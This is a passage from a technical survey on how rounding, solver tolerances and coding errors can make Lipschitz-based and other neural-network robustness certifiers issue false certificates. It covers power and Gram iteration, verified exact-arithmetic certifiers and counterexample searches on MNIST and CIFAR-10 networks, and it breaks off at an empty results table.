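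### Attacks on other kinds of verifier

Most early attacks on neural network verifiers targeted ones that are not Lipschitz-based. These attacks are still relevant because any method that certifies nearly every robust input must certify some whose margin is close to zero at the worst perturbed input x′.

Mixed-integer verifiers are the tightest of these. They describe the network and the allowed perturbations as a set of constraints, and a solver searches for the smallest margin that satisfies them. In exact arithmetic, the result is not conservative. β-CROWN propagates lower and upper bounds on the neurons' values through the network, and Jin and colleagues treat it as conservative. Neither method uses a Lipschitz constant.

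To test them, Jin and colleagues moved each MNIST image in steps of 10⁻⁵ until the network's classification changed. They then ran the verifier on the original image at exactly the distance reached. It should never certify the image at that distance, because an adversarial example lies there.

| Network | Verifier | Adversarial images found | Wrongly certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hidden neurons, ordinary training | mixed-integer | 9,671 | 1,531 (15.8%) |
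| 100 hidden neurons, hidden weights and biases kept positive | mixed-integer | 8,406 | 5,108 (60.8%) |
| 1 hidden neuron, hidden weights and biases kept positive | β-CROWN | 2,078 | 53 (2.6%) |

These rates all use rounded lengths, so they correspond to the 50% figure for random linear classifiers, not the 5% figure. They are also a poor measure of tightness. When the hidden weights and biases are positive and pixel values cannot be negative, every ReLU stays on and the network is linear. β-CROWN should then be nearly exact, yet it had the lowest error rate of the three. The solver's own numerical errors probably explain much of the difference. Jia and Rinard note that such solvers usually work in floating point and do not attempt exact arithmetic.

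Jin and colleagues also attacked randomized smoothing, with success rates of up to 21.11%. Randomized smoothing is related to the Lipschitz check because, as Brau and colleagues show, its certified radius is a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant once the class probabilities are suitably transformed. But most of the successful attacks probably exploited sampling noise, since the highest success rate fell to 4.79% in the same setting when the number of noisy copies per image rose from 100 to 10,000. Using more copies reduces sampling noise but not rounding error.

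Jia and Rinard's experiment shows the role of the leftover margin more clearly. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete mixed-integer verifier, meaning that in exact arithmetic it would certify every robust input and no others. They used convolutional networks that adversarial training had made robust, and they bounded the largest change to any pixel value, not the Euclidean norm of the perturbation.

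They began by dimming an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. Next they used the verifier to find the image within the perturbation bound that had the smallest margin. Finally they added random changes to patches of that image, at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel in each step, and kept any change that lowered the margin further.

They tried this on 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using five implementations of the same network on CPUs and GPUs. They found adversarial images in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. One implementation used Winograd convolution, a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors, and it accounted for 32 of the 82 successes in 64 attempts.

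Whether the attack succeeded depended largely on the margin that remained before the random changes. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where this margin was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. In 18 of those, the margin was already negative, so the random changes were not needed. The largest margin that the random changes overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. In the failed cases the margin was larger, up to 3.7, either because the verifier had run out of time during the search or because its arithmetic differed from the network's.

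Jia and Rinard then ran CROWN, a looser bound-propagation verifier that is not Lipschitz-based either, on the MNIST images. MIPVerify had certified all 32 original images and all of their dimmed, near-boundary versions. CROWN certified 29 of the originals and none of the dimmed versions. On these images, its looser bounds eliminated every certificate that the attack was designed to break, but also three certificates for original images.

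CROWN is still unsound. The dimmed images lay at MIPVerify's threshold, not at CROWN's, and Jia and Rinard defeated CROWN with a network they designed themselves. Within the perturbation bound, one ReLU in this network stayed off and all the others stayed on. CROWN could prove this, so its bounds had almost no slack. It certified the answer even though the winning class led by just 10⁻⁷, and Jia and Rinard found adversarial inputs for all five implementations.

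Conservatism therefore depends on the network as well as the method, and this is also true for Lipschitz constants. The layer-by-layer product is exact for a linear network in which each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Someone who chooses the weights can build such a network, so the average conservatism measured on ordinary networks gives no protection against one built maliciously.

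### How loose the constants are in practice

Murray measured how loose a global Lipschitz constant is on Tobler and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. At ε = 0.141, the exact check certifies 46.1% of the 10,000 test images. Murray attacked all 10,000 images with several gradient-based methods, each with 100 steps and five restarts, and counted an attack as successful only if exact calculation showed that the adversarial image lay within ε of the original. The attacks changed the network's answer for 3,342 images, so at least 33.4% of the answers were not robust. The remaining 20.5% were neither certified nor successfully attacked.

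The share of answers that are robust must lie between 46.1% and 66.6%. The check therefore certifies at least 69% of the robust answers, and possibly far more, because attacks can miss adversarial examples. Murray takes the gap between the two figures as a sign that the global constant is loose for this network. That looseness reduces the number of certificates, but it also helps explain why a search around ordinary test images found no false certificate at this ε. The gap is a count of images, so it doesn't show how conservative any particular certificate is.

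A tighter method can also lose its advantage once it has to allow for rounding. Murray compared the Lipschitz check with DeepPoly, another bound-propagation verifier. On the CIFAR-10 network, DeepPoly reached a verified robust accuracy of 41.3% in exact arithmetic, compared with 36.0% for the Lipschitz check, although it covered a smaller set of perturbations. With an allowance for float32 rounding, DeepPoly fell to 3.0% and the Lipschitz check to 27.5%.

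Tightness alone does not explain this. On Fashion MNIST, DeepPoly was looser to begin with, yet it lost far more, falling from 49.4% to 17.5% while the Lipschitz check fell only from 79.5% to 79.1%. Murray attributes the difference to how the rounding allowances accumulate. DeepPoly adds a rounding term for each product in its analysis, and these terms compound through the network, whereas the Lipschitz check makes a single deduction from the margin.

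### Recent work that tightens the constant

The layer-by-layer product is loose mainly because successive layers tend to stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4. But together the two layers leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

One remedy is to keep the network and calculate a tighter constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes SeqLip, a method that accounts for the alignment between neighbouring layers. Another method, LipSDP, treats the whole network as one optimization problem, with constraints describing how the activation functions can behave. Both methods give global constants.

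Local constants can be tighter still, because many ReLUs cannot switch on or off within a small region. But *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that computing the exact local constant is NP-complete, which in practice rules it out for large networks. According to the review, methods that compute it exactly work only on small networks. CLEVER, a faster method, estimates the constant from a random sample of gradients. This estimate may be too low, so it doesn't yield a valid certificate.

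*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) splits the large optimization problem into smaller ones and bounds the slope of each neuron's activation function separately, within the region around the input. This gives a tighter proven upper bound than ignoring the region would. Any such method affects fragility by bringing L closer to K. It can then certify more inputs, but the additional ones are those with the least margin.

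The other remedy is to design the network so that the simple product is already tight. An orthogonal matrix leaves the length of every vector unchanged, so the product is exact for a chain of them. ReLU can shorten vectors, which can make the product loose again, so designers often replace it with a function that preserves length, such as one that sorts values in pairs or takes the absolute value of some of them.

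Two recent designs show how far this approach has come. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build each layer from the formula

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

In exact arithmetic, W is orthogonal whenever the columns of V are linearly independent, so training can adjust V freely. Hu and colleagues adjust the orthogonal matrices directly. They also proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image, and reverses its sign if the entry is −1. They therefore dropped convolutions and used plain shifts to combine information from neighbouring pixels.

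Certified accuracy has risen over the same period. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255, Hu and colleagues reported certified accuracy of 61.4% for an orthogonal network from 2021, 70.6% for Lai and colleagues' network, and 73.2% for their own largest network trained without extra data. But the networks also grew, from 21 million parameters to 68 million and then 256 million.

Networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, all trained with additional synthetic images, allow a fairer comparison of the layers. Seven types reached certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3%. One of them, which had no special layers and only discouraged large Lipschitz constants during training, reached 78.1%. The choice of layer therefore made little difference at this size.

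It may matter more for fragility. If every layer preserves the length of gradients as well as of signals, the margin has slope L in some direction at almost every input, provided L is computed from the difference between the rows of the last matrix. Over short distances, before any activation switches, such a network behaves like the linear classifier, and its certificate is not conservative in the worst direction. Over longer distances the steepest direction can change, which makes the certificate somewhat conservative again.

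A norm-preserving network running in a 16-bit format would have certificates with very little slack and large rounding errors. Jin and colleagues, Jia and Rinard, and Murray all attacked other kinds of network, so their success rates are no guide to how often this kind would produce false certificates.

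## Errors in the computed Lipschitz constant

The argument so far has assumed that L is a valid upper bound, but a program can normally only approximate the spectral norms it multiplies to get L. An L that is too high only makes some inputs fail wrongly, but if L is too low, some inputs pass wrongly and the proof behind their certificates no longer holds.

If the computed constant is too low by a fraction η, the margin threshold is too low by η × L × ε. Every input whose margin falls short of the correct threshold by less than that amount still gets a certificate. Many of these certificates may be true because the Lipschitz bound is conservative, but the bound has little slack for norm-preserving networks.

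Errors in separate layers also compound. If a network has ten layers and the program computes each layer's norm 0.1% too low, the product is too low by a factor of 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990, or about 1%. If L × ε should be 0.3, the program compares margins with 0.297, and inputs up to 0.003 short of the correct threshold pass. For the CIFAR-10 network used earlier, a 1% error in the certified radius puts about 25 of 10,000 test images at risk, far more than float32 rounding of the margin does.

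Overestimates compound in the same way. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy et al., 2023) compares several ways of bounding the layer norms of ResNet-18, a standard image network. One older method overestimated most layers by less than 30% and none by more than 82%, but its bound for the whole network was 88 times the reference value. A certifier therefore needs estimates of the layer norms that are never too low and at most slightly too high.

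### Power iteration, which approaches the norm from below

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of a matrix W by searching for the direction that W stretches most. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, and repeats. Each round stretches the part of v in that direction more than the rest, so v gradually turns towards it. The estimate at any step is ‖Wv‖/‖v‖.

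Take the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It triples the vector (1, 1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, and its spectral norm is 3. WᵀW has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Starting from (1, 0), power iteration gives:

| Round trips | v | Wv | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2.236 |
| 1 | (5, 4) | (14, 13) | 2.984 |
| 2 | (41, 40) | (122, 121) | 2.9998 |
| 3 | (365, 364) | (1094, 1093) | 2.999997 |

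The estimates approach 3 but never reach it. In exact arithmetic they can't exceed it, because the spectral norm is by definition the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Power iteration has to stop after finitely many steps, so it underestimates the norm, which makes the certified radius too large.

It can also fail altogether. If the starting vector is (1, −1), every round trip returns the same vector and the estimate stays at 1. A random start will almost never be exactly this bad, but one close to (1, −1) needs many more steps.

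### Gram iteration, which approaches it from above

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is an easily computed upper bound on the spectral norm. The bound holds because the Frobenius norm also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, and the spectral norm is the largest singular value. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches certain perpendicular directions. In the example they are 3 and 1, so the Frobenius norm is √(9 + 1), or about 3.162.

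The Frobenius norm and a similar simple formula are too loose to use directly. Murray found that they overestimated the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16. Over all the layers, these factors multiplied to between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, which would have left no input certified.

Gram iteration tightens the bound by making the largest singular value dominate the sum. It replaces W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value, and repeats this on the result. After a few squarings it takes the Frobenius norm and then undoes the squarings by taking the same number of square roots. For the same matrix:

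| Squarings | Matrix | Frobenius norm | After the square roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3.162 | 3.162 |
| 1 | (5, 4), (4, 5) | 9.055 | 3.009 |
| 2 | (41, 40), (40, 41) | 81.006 | 3.00006 |
| 3 | (3281, 3280), (3280, 3281) | 6561.00008 | 3.000000004 |

Every value in the last column is above 3, so the program can stop at any point and still have a valid bound. It also needs no random start. The error falls much faster than in power iteration, because each step squares the ratio between the singular values instead of multiplying the unwanted part of the vector by a fixed factor.

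Real layers have many singular values close to the largest, which slows both methods. Delattre and colleagues tested the methods on 100 random matrices, each with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The last column of the table below shows what the average error would become over ten such layers.

| Method | Steps | Average relative error | Time | Over ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | 10 | −3.3% | 1.1 ms | −28% |
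| Power iteration | 100 | −0.14% | 10 ms | −1.4% |
| Power iteration | 1,000 | −0.00024% | 104 ms | −0.0024% |
| Gram iteration | 10 | +0.00068% | 1.8 ms | +0.0068% |
| Gram iteration | 12 | +4 × 10⁻¹⁰% | 2.1 ms | +4 × 10⁻⁹% |

On some of the matrices, power iteration needed about 5,000 steps to converge fully. After 100 steps, the average error was still more than 20,000 times the unit roundoff of float32. This error comes from stopping the iteration early and would be just as large in exact arithmetic.

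A formula meant as an upper bound can still underestimate the norm if it uses power iteration internally. One such formula for convolutional layers takes the smallest of four matrix norms. With 50 steps of power iteration, it gave 2.03 for a ResNet-18 layer whose reference norm was 2.05.

A bound can also be valid for a layer that differs from the one in the network. A convolution near the edge of an image needs pixel values from beyond the edge. Most networks fill these in with zeros, but the 2023 version of Gram iteration assumed that the image wraps around. For one ResNet-18 layer, it gave a bound of 4.39, below the reference value of 4.41 for the zero-filled layer. The reference came from power iteration, so any error in it should make it too low.

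In *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024) derived a correction factor that restores the guarantee. With t = 5 in their formula, it raises the bound by about 0.5% for a 3 × 3 filter on an image 224 pixels wide. They also adapted Gram iteration to work directly on zero-padded layers. On layers small enough to write out as a full matrix, 100 steps of power iteration again gave a value below the true norm.

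### Three flaws in a published certifier

Leino and colleagues' certifier uses power iteration. When Tobler and colleagues examined its code, they found three further ways to make it issue wrong certificates. Two rely on coding errors and the third on rounding.

One coding error is in the step that rescales the vector. After each round trip, a program normally divides the vector by its length to keep the numbers from overflowing or vanishing. Leino and colleagues' program divides by the length plus 10⁻⁹, to avoid dividing by zero. This makes no practical difference when the length is near 1, but a layer with small weights can produce a vector much shorter than 10⁻⁹, and the division then leaves it far too short. In one example, the layer is a single weight of 10⁻⁵, so a round trip multiplies the vector by 10⁻¹⁰ and the division leaves it at one eleventh of its proper length. The program computed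 this layer's norm as 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, almost 6% too low.

Tobler and colleagues then exploited the error on a full-size network. They trained an ordinary MNIST classifier to 98.45% accuracy, with no attempt at robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel, so the network's true sensitivity stayed essentially the same. But the halved weights eventually became small enough to trigger the error, and the computed constants became tiny.

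At ε = 1.58, the program reported a verified robust accuracy of 98.42%. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the test images it had certified, so more than 86% of its certificates were false. The network that Leino and colleagues had trained for robustness reached only 63% at the same ε, so 98% should have looked suspicious, but an attacker who stopped halving earlier could presumably get a more believable figure. The danger is greatest for people who download a network and use the certifier to check its author's claims.

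Exact arithmetic would not have prevented this, because adding 10⁻⁹ gives the wrong answer however precisely a computer does it.

The rounding flaw appears when weights are smaller still. Tobler and colleagues built a network with one input, two scores and weights of about ±1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest size that float32 can store at full precision. The margin constant L should have been 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸, but the program computed 0, probably because computing a vector's length involves squaring its entries, and the square of such a small number underflows to zero. With L = 0 the threshold is zero for every ε, so the program certified every output at every perturbation bound. Robust training didn't repair the network, because the gradients were also computed as zero and the weights never changed.

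The other coding error is the mishandling of tied scores described earlier. It affects the check, not the constant, so an exact L would not prevent it.

Even if all three flaws were corrected, the program would still approximate norms from below. Tobler and colleagues consider it good enough for training, where a slightly low Lipschitz constant does little harm, but they recommend certifying the trained network with a verified program.

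### Exact arithmetic in a verified program

They wrote that program in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks mathematically that code meets its specification. The Gram routine's specification requires it to return a number at least as large as the spectral norm of its input matrix. The code stores every number as an exact fraction, so it rounds only where the programmer tells it to.

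One difficulty with using fractions is that square roots are usually irrational, so no fraction can equal them. The program uses Heron's method, which starts from a number r at or above √x and repeatedly replaces r with the average of r and x/r. For x = 10, it goes from 10 to 5.5, 3.659, 3.196 and 3.1625, while √10 is 3.1623. In exact arithmetic the average never falls below the true root, so the program can stop after any step and still have an upper bound. It normally stops once a step changes the value by no more than 10⁻¹¹.

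The other difficulty is that each squaring of the matrix roughly doubles the number of digits in the fractions, which would be unmanageable after 12 squarings. The program therefore divides each matrix by an upper bound on its Frobenius norm and cuts the entries off after 16 decimal places. Cutting off digits can lower the norm, but by no more than the norm of the matrix of discarded digits. The program bounds that amount and adds it back when it undoes the squarings.

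This design always overestimates the constant, sometimes by a huge factor. For the network with the tiny weights, it computed 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is about 10²⁶ times too large. An overestimate this large is useless for certifying that network, but it cannot cause a false certificate.

In their proof, Tobler and colleagues assumed some standard facts of linear algebra without proving them in Dafny, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that the norm of WᵀW is the square of the norm of W. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and its guarantee does not cover rounding errors that occur when the network runs.

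On ordinary networks the bounds are tight. The newer program's constants are never too low, and those from power iteration are never too high, apart from rounding. The two programs differ by 30 certified CIFAR-10 images, so the older one wrongly certified at most roughly 30 test images because of its constants.

The drawback is that the computation is slow. With 12 squarings, the constants for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours on a laptop, compared with 17 minutes for the MNIST network with 11 squarings. Most of the difference comes from the CIFAR-10 network's first layer, which has 3,072 inputs, because the time needed to multiply matrices grows with the cube of their size. The program needs to compute the constants only once per network, but 19 hours is a long time for a network with about 1,500 hidden neurons.

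### Gram iteration in float64 with tracked error

Running Gram iteration in ordinary floating-point arithmetic saves time, but the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the spectral norm. This matters most when the iteration has nearly converged. Early on, the Frobenius norm exceeds the spectral norm by much more than a rounding error. After 12 squarings in Delattre and colleagues' tests, the gap was about 4 × 10⁻¹² of the norm, which is much smaller than a single float32 rounding error.

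The first squaring of the small matrix should give rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Suppose coarse arithmetic makes every entry 0.01 too low, giving rows (4.99, 3.99) and (3.99, 4.99). The spectral norm of this matrix is 8.98 instead of 9. Further squarings will converge on 8.98, whose square root, 2.9967, is below the true norm of 3. A program can correct this by adding the largest effect that the error could have had. The four errors of 0.01 have a Frobenius norm of 0.02, and adding this to 8.98 gives 9, so the square root is 3 again.

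Murray turned this into an algorithm that does the expensive multiplications in float64 and most of the bookkeeping in exact fractions. Each squaring of a matrix A goes as follows:

1. Compute AᵀA in float64, and calculate an upper bound on the Frobenius norm of the rounding error. The bound is roughly p × u × ‖A‖², where p is the number of products in each sum, u is the unit roundoff and ‖A‖ is here the Frobenius norm.
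2. Divide the result by c, an upper bound on its Frobenius norm, so that the next squaring cannot overflow. Round the entries back to float64 and measure how much this changes the matrix.
3. Add the two errors, after dividing the first by c, and record the sum as δ.

After the last squaring, the program bounds the Frobenius norm of the final matrix and works back through the squarings. For each one, it adds the recorded δ, multiplies by c and takes the square root, rounding up. Even for sums of 3,072 products, p × u is about 3 × 10⁻¹³ in float64, so the allowance barely loosens the bound.

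Murray also used the fact that W and Wᵀ have the same spectral norm, so the program can start with WWᵀ instead of WᵀW. For the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, WWᵀ is 512 × 512 and WᵀW is 3,072 × 3,072. Using the smaller matrix cut the time for that layer from minutes to seconds.

Computing all the norms of the CIFAR-10 network with the new method took 19.5 seconds. Murray says the exact calculation takes tens of hours. The new method is about 3,500 times faster than the 19 hours published by Tobler and colleagues, although Murray used a newer laptop. On the three image networks, the two methods agree to within 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of each layer's norm. Over ten layers, the difference could add up to 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would shift a threshold of 0.3 by about 10⁻¹⁰. Both methods give upper bounds, so this difference can only cause wrong failures.

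The speed does come with a weaker guarantee about the code. Murray proved the algorithm correct in Rocq, a proof assistant, for every run that passes its checks for overflow and excessive length. But the certifier itself is an unverified Python program, which Murray validated by comparing its real-arithmetic results with those of the verified certifier. Someone who wants the strongest assurance could still run the exact program once and store the result. For larger networks that isn't practical, and error-tracked float64 is the better choice. (Murray's own certificate uses these norms and also deducts a bound on the network's rounding.)

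### Layers built to have a constant of 1

Many networks make this calculation unnecessary by using layers designed to have norm at most 1. The certifier then takes the product of the norms to be 1 without measuring them. The product can still exceed 1 if the weights in use don't keep every layer's norm within that bound.

Some network designs guarantee their Lipschitz bound only if an internal iteration runs to convergence. Prach and Lampert (2022) marked six such methods in a list of earlier ways to train Lipschitz networks, in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*. One of the six divides a layer by a norm estimated with power iteration. Before convergence, the estimate is too low, so the resulting layer has a norm slightly above 1.

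Their own method needs no iteration. It divides each column of any matrix P by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of PᵀP. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), both sums are 5 + 4 = 9, so the method divides both columns by 3. The new rows are (2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3), and the norm is exactly 1. For other matrices the norm may be well below 1, which loses some certificates. Delattre and colleagues (2024) reduced this loss by using later Gram iterates in place of PᵀP. On a small CIFAR-10 network, certified accuracy at ε = 0.141 rose from 62.8% to 63.5%.

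A guarantee derived in closed form can fail once the weights are rounded for storage. Neither 1/3 nor 2/3 has a finite binary expansion, and both round up in float32, so the stored matrix has a norm of 1 + 2⁻²⁵, or about 1.00000003. In bfloat16 the same matrix has a norm of 513/512, which is 0.2% too high. The product of the norms of ten such layers would be about 1.02 instead of 1. The certifier should therefore bound the norm of the weights in the format that the network will use, rather than rely on the formula that produced them.

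The published tolerances are much wider than float32 rounding alone would require. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that collects these layers and tests each one. The tests allow singular values to differ from 1 by at most 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻³, depending on the method. A typical layer may be much closer to 1 than the tests require. But if the largest singular value in each of ten layers exceeded 1 by the full 5 × 10⁻³, their product would be 1.051, and a threshold of 0.3 would be too low by 0.015. At 10⁻⁴ per layer, it would be too low by only 0.0003.

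The same tests uncovered a coding error with a much larger effect. Householder activations reflect pairs of values and are supposed to preserve length. The original code for one of these activations omitted a factor of 1/√2, so its Lipschitz constant was √2 instead of 1. In a network with ten such activations, the true constant can be up to 32 times the assumed one. After Boissin and colleagues restored the factor, all the singular values were within 10⁻⁵ of 1.

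### Constants from semidefinite programming

LipSDP and related methods give tighter constants than the layer-by-layer product, but they depend on a numerical solver. They build a matrix from the network's weights, a number F and some adjustable non-negative numbers. If the matrix is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive), then 1/√F is a valid Lipschitz constant. The solver searches for the largest F that satisfies this condition.

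The best F lies at the limit of what the condition allows, where one eigenvalue is about to reach zero. But *In SDP relaxations, inaccurate solvers do robust optimization* (2018) explains that a floating-point solver meets its equations only within a tolerance, such as 10⁻⁸, and accepts matrices with slightly negative eigenvalues. The paper treats the solver as if it were solving a slightly relaxed problem exactly. For LipSDP, relaxing the condition allows a larger F and therefore a smaller Lipschitz constant, which is again the dangerous direction.

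A solver's tolerance can make the computed constant too low, even for a network with one input, one ReLU neuron and one output. If the weights are w₁ and w₂, the matrix has rows (1, −λw₁/2) and (−λw₁/2, λ − Fw₂²), where λ is the adjustable number. When both weights are 1, the largest F that allows nonnegative eigenvalues is 1, which correctly gives a constant of 1. If the solver accepts eigenvalues down to −10⁻⁸, it can raise F to 1 + 2 × 10⁻⁸, which makes the constant about 10⁻⁸ too low.

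If w₁ is 1,000, the true constant is also 1,000 and F should be 10⁻⁶. The same tolerance lets the solver reach 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, so the computed constant is 995, which is 0.5% too low. A tolerance that looks negligible can therefore cause a substantial error if the weights are badly scaled.

A certifier does not need to rely on the solver's accuracy, because any F and λ that satisfy the condition give a valid constant. In the last example, F = 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ and λ = 2 × 10⁻⁶ satisfy it with a margin and give a constant of 1,005. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* similarly checks the matrix condition again after the solver finishes and uses a closed-form solution if the check fails. If this second check also runs in floating point, it may compute the wrong sign for an eigenvalue very close to zero. Lowering F slightly and checking the condition in exact fractions would prevent this error.

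## Rounding in the network's own outputs

An exact certifier avoids rounding in its own calculation, but the network's scores are still rounded, both at x and at the inputs x′ that the certificate covers. The certifier can therefore still issue a false certificate.

### Why the running network has no useful Lipschitz constant

For example, a classifier with one input x and two classes might compute its margin as (x + 1) − 1 and answer A if the margin is above zero and B otherwise. In exact arithmetic the margin is x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

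In float32, the numbers just above 1 are 2⁻²³ apart. For small positive x, the sum x + 1 therefore rounds to 1 until x passes 2⁻²⁴, then jumps to 1 + 2⁻²³. The computed margin jumps with it, from 0 to 2⁻²³. But float32 numbers just above 2⁻²⁴ are 2⁻⁴⁷ apart, so two neighbouring inputs can lie on opposite sides of the jump. The computed margin then changes by 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as much as the input.

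This is enough to make a certificate false. At the input just above 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸), the exact margin is larger than ε = 5 × 10⁻⁸, so the exact classifier is robust there. The running classifier computes an even larger margin, 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and the check passes. Yet the running classifier outputs B at the neighbouring input, only 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ away.

More operations can increase the ratio. If the program adds 2⁻²⁴ to x before it adds the 1, the exact function still has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the computed output jumps by the same amount as before between two inputs only 2⁻⁷¹ apart, so the ratio is 2⁴⁸.

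Murray says that floating-point execution is not a Lipschitz function because of jumps like these. Strictly speaking, float32 has only finitely many numbers, so some finite constant holds for all of them, but it is too large to help a certifier. With a constant of 17 million and ε = 0.3, an answer would need a margin of about 5 million to pass.

A moderate increase in L doesn't work at every ε either. If the rounding errors in two margins can differ by up to 10⁻⁶, L must increase by only 0.000003 at ε = 0.3 but by 25 at ε = 4 × 10⁻⁸. For one fixed ε, some increase would be enough, but choosing it requires knowing how large the errors can be, and in that case they can be subtracted from the margin without changing L.

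### A search for false certificates at any distance

The toy classifier does not show whether real certificates fail in this way. A Lipschitz check usually overestimates how far the margin can fall, and the overestimate might have been larger than the rounding error. Murray tested this on Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier, using their own MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, which have eight to twelve hidden layers of 128 to 512 neurons. The results here come from the November 2026 version of the paper.

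Murray ran the networks in a program that rounds every operation as IEEE 754 prescribes. The first search asked only whether any counterexample exists, at any ε and for any float32 input. For each attempt it went as follows:

1. Start from a test image and use DeepFool, a standard adversarial attack, to find a nearby image that gets a different class. If the running network does not change its answer there, continue along the same line until it does.
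2. Search by halving along the line between the two images for a pair of points with different classes, where the certifier certifies the first point at exactly the distance between them.
3. Move the first point outwards as far as possible while it keeps its class and the certifier still certifies it at its distance from the second.
4. Check the final pair again in exact fractions, confirming the distance, the two classes and the certifier's verdict.

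The search found counterexamples for all three networks, and Murray stopped after 30 for each. Murray also repeated the search with the same networks running in float16 and float64. The last column below gives the radii divided by the unit roundoff of the format.

| Format | Perturbation bounds of the counterexamples | In unit roundoffs |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ | 0.8 to 18 |
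| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.7 to 34 |
| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.9 to 45 |

The radii differ by a factor of more than a trillion between float16 and float64, but they are nearly the same when measured in unit roundoffs. This is good evidence that rounding causes the failures. It also shows that switching to float64 makes the false certificates much harder to encounter but does not eliminate them.

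The counterexamples prove that the certifier is unsound for a network running in float32, but their radii are far too small to matter for ordinary images. One brightness level in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so two different 8-bit images are always at least 2,000 times further apart than the most distant of these pairs. In float16, the largest radius is more than two brightness levels of a single pixel, which is enough to include other 8-bit images, although the points that the search found were not 8-bit images.

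### A search among ordinary images

A user would want to know whether any certified test image has another image within ε that the running network classifies differently. The second search looked for such pairs at the standard perturbation bounds of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, and required both images to have 8-bit pixel values. At ε = 0.3, an MNIST image can change by 76 brightness levels in one pixel, or by an average of between two and three levels across all 784 pixels.

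The certifier certifies about 22,500 test images across the three networks. Murray attacked each image with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that most reduces the winning class's lead and returns to the allowed region whenever it leaves. Each attack took 200 steps and restarted five times. After every step, the program rounded the image to 8-bit values. If this put the image further than ε from the original, the program moved the most changed pixels back one level at a time. It then classified the image in float32.

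It found no counterexample on any of the three networks. Rounding errors can refute a certificate only if they exceed the slack plus the conservatism. These networks have tiny rounding errors, and most of their certificates have plenty of slack. The earlier density estimate also suggests this result, since it puts far less than one image per test set within a few hundred float32 unit roundoffs of the threshold, even before counting the conservatism.

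The 22,500 failed attacks are substantial evidence that adversarial images caused only by rounding are rare at these distances. They don't prove that the certificates are true, since an attack that follows gradients can easily miss such an image.

### Large biases that cancel

Murray then increased the rounding errors while leaving almost everything in the certifier's calculation unchanged. Tobler and colleagues' networks have no biases. Murray added the same large bias B to every neuron in the last hidden layer and gave the output layer a second bias that subtracts B's contribution to each score. In exact arithmetic, the two biases cancel.

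In float32, adding B and then subtracting it leaves a rounding error. Suppose B is one million and a neuron's value would have been 0.34. With the bias it becomes 1,000,000.34, but float32 numbers of this size are 1/16 apart, so the computer stores 1,000,000.3125. The output layer then subtracts the million, leaving 0.3125. A value of 0.35 would be stored as 1,000,000.375 and end up as 0.375. Rounding increases the difference between the two values from 0.01 to 0.0625.

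The output layer then adds to the error by multiplying 128 of these large numbers by its weights and summing the products, with each operation rounding in proportion to the size of its result. Subtracting the second bias brings the score back to its normal size but cannot restore the lost digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the smallest example of this, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in float32 and 1 in float64. The numbers in this part of the network are about a million times larger than before, so the deviation grows by about the same factor, while the differences that decide the class stay the same.

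The Lipschitz constants don't change, because they depend only on the weight matrices. The margins change only a little. In exact arithmetic, the main difference is that the added million keeps every ReLU in the last hidden layer switched on, so negative values that ReLU would have replaced with zero now reach the output. For MNIST, this and the extra rounding lowered test accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33% and the number of certified images from 9,574 to 9,549. The other two networks each lost less than two percentage points of accuracy.

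Murray ran the 8-bit search again on the altered networks, at the same perturbation bounds, and this time it found counterexamples on all three:

| Network | ε | Bias B | Gap between float32 numbers near B | Certificates refuted | Share of all certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
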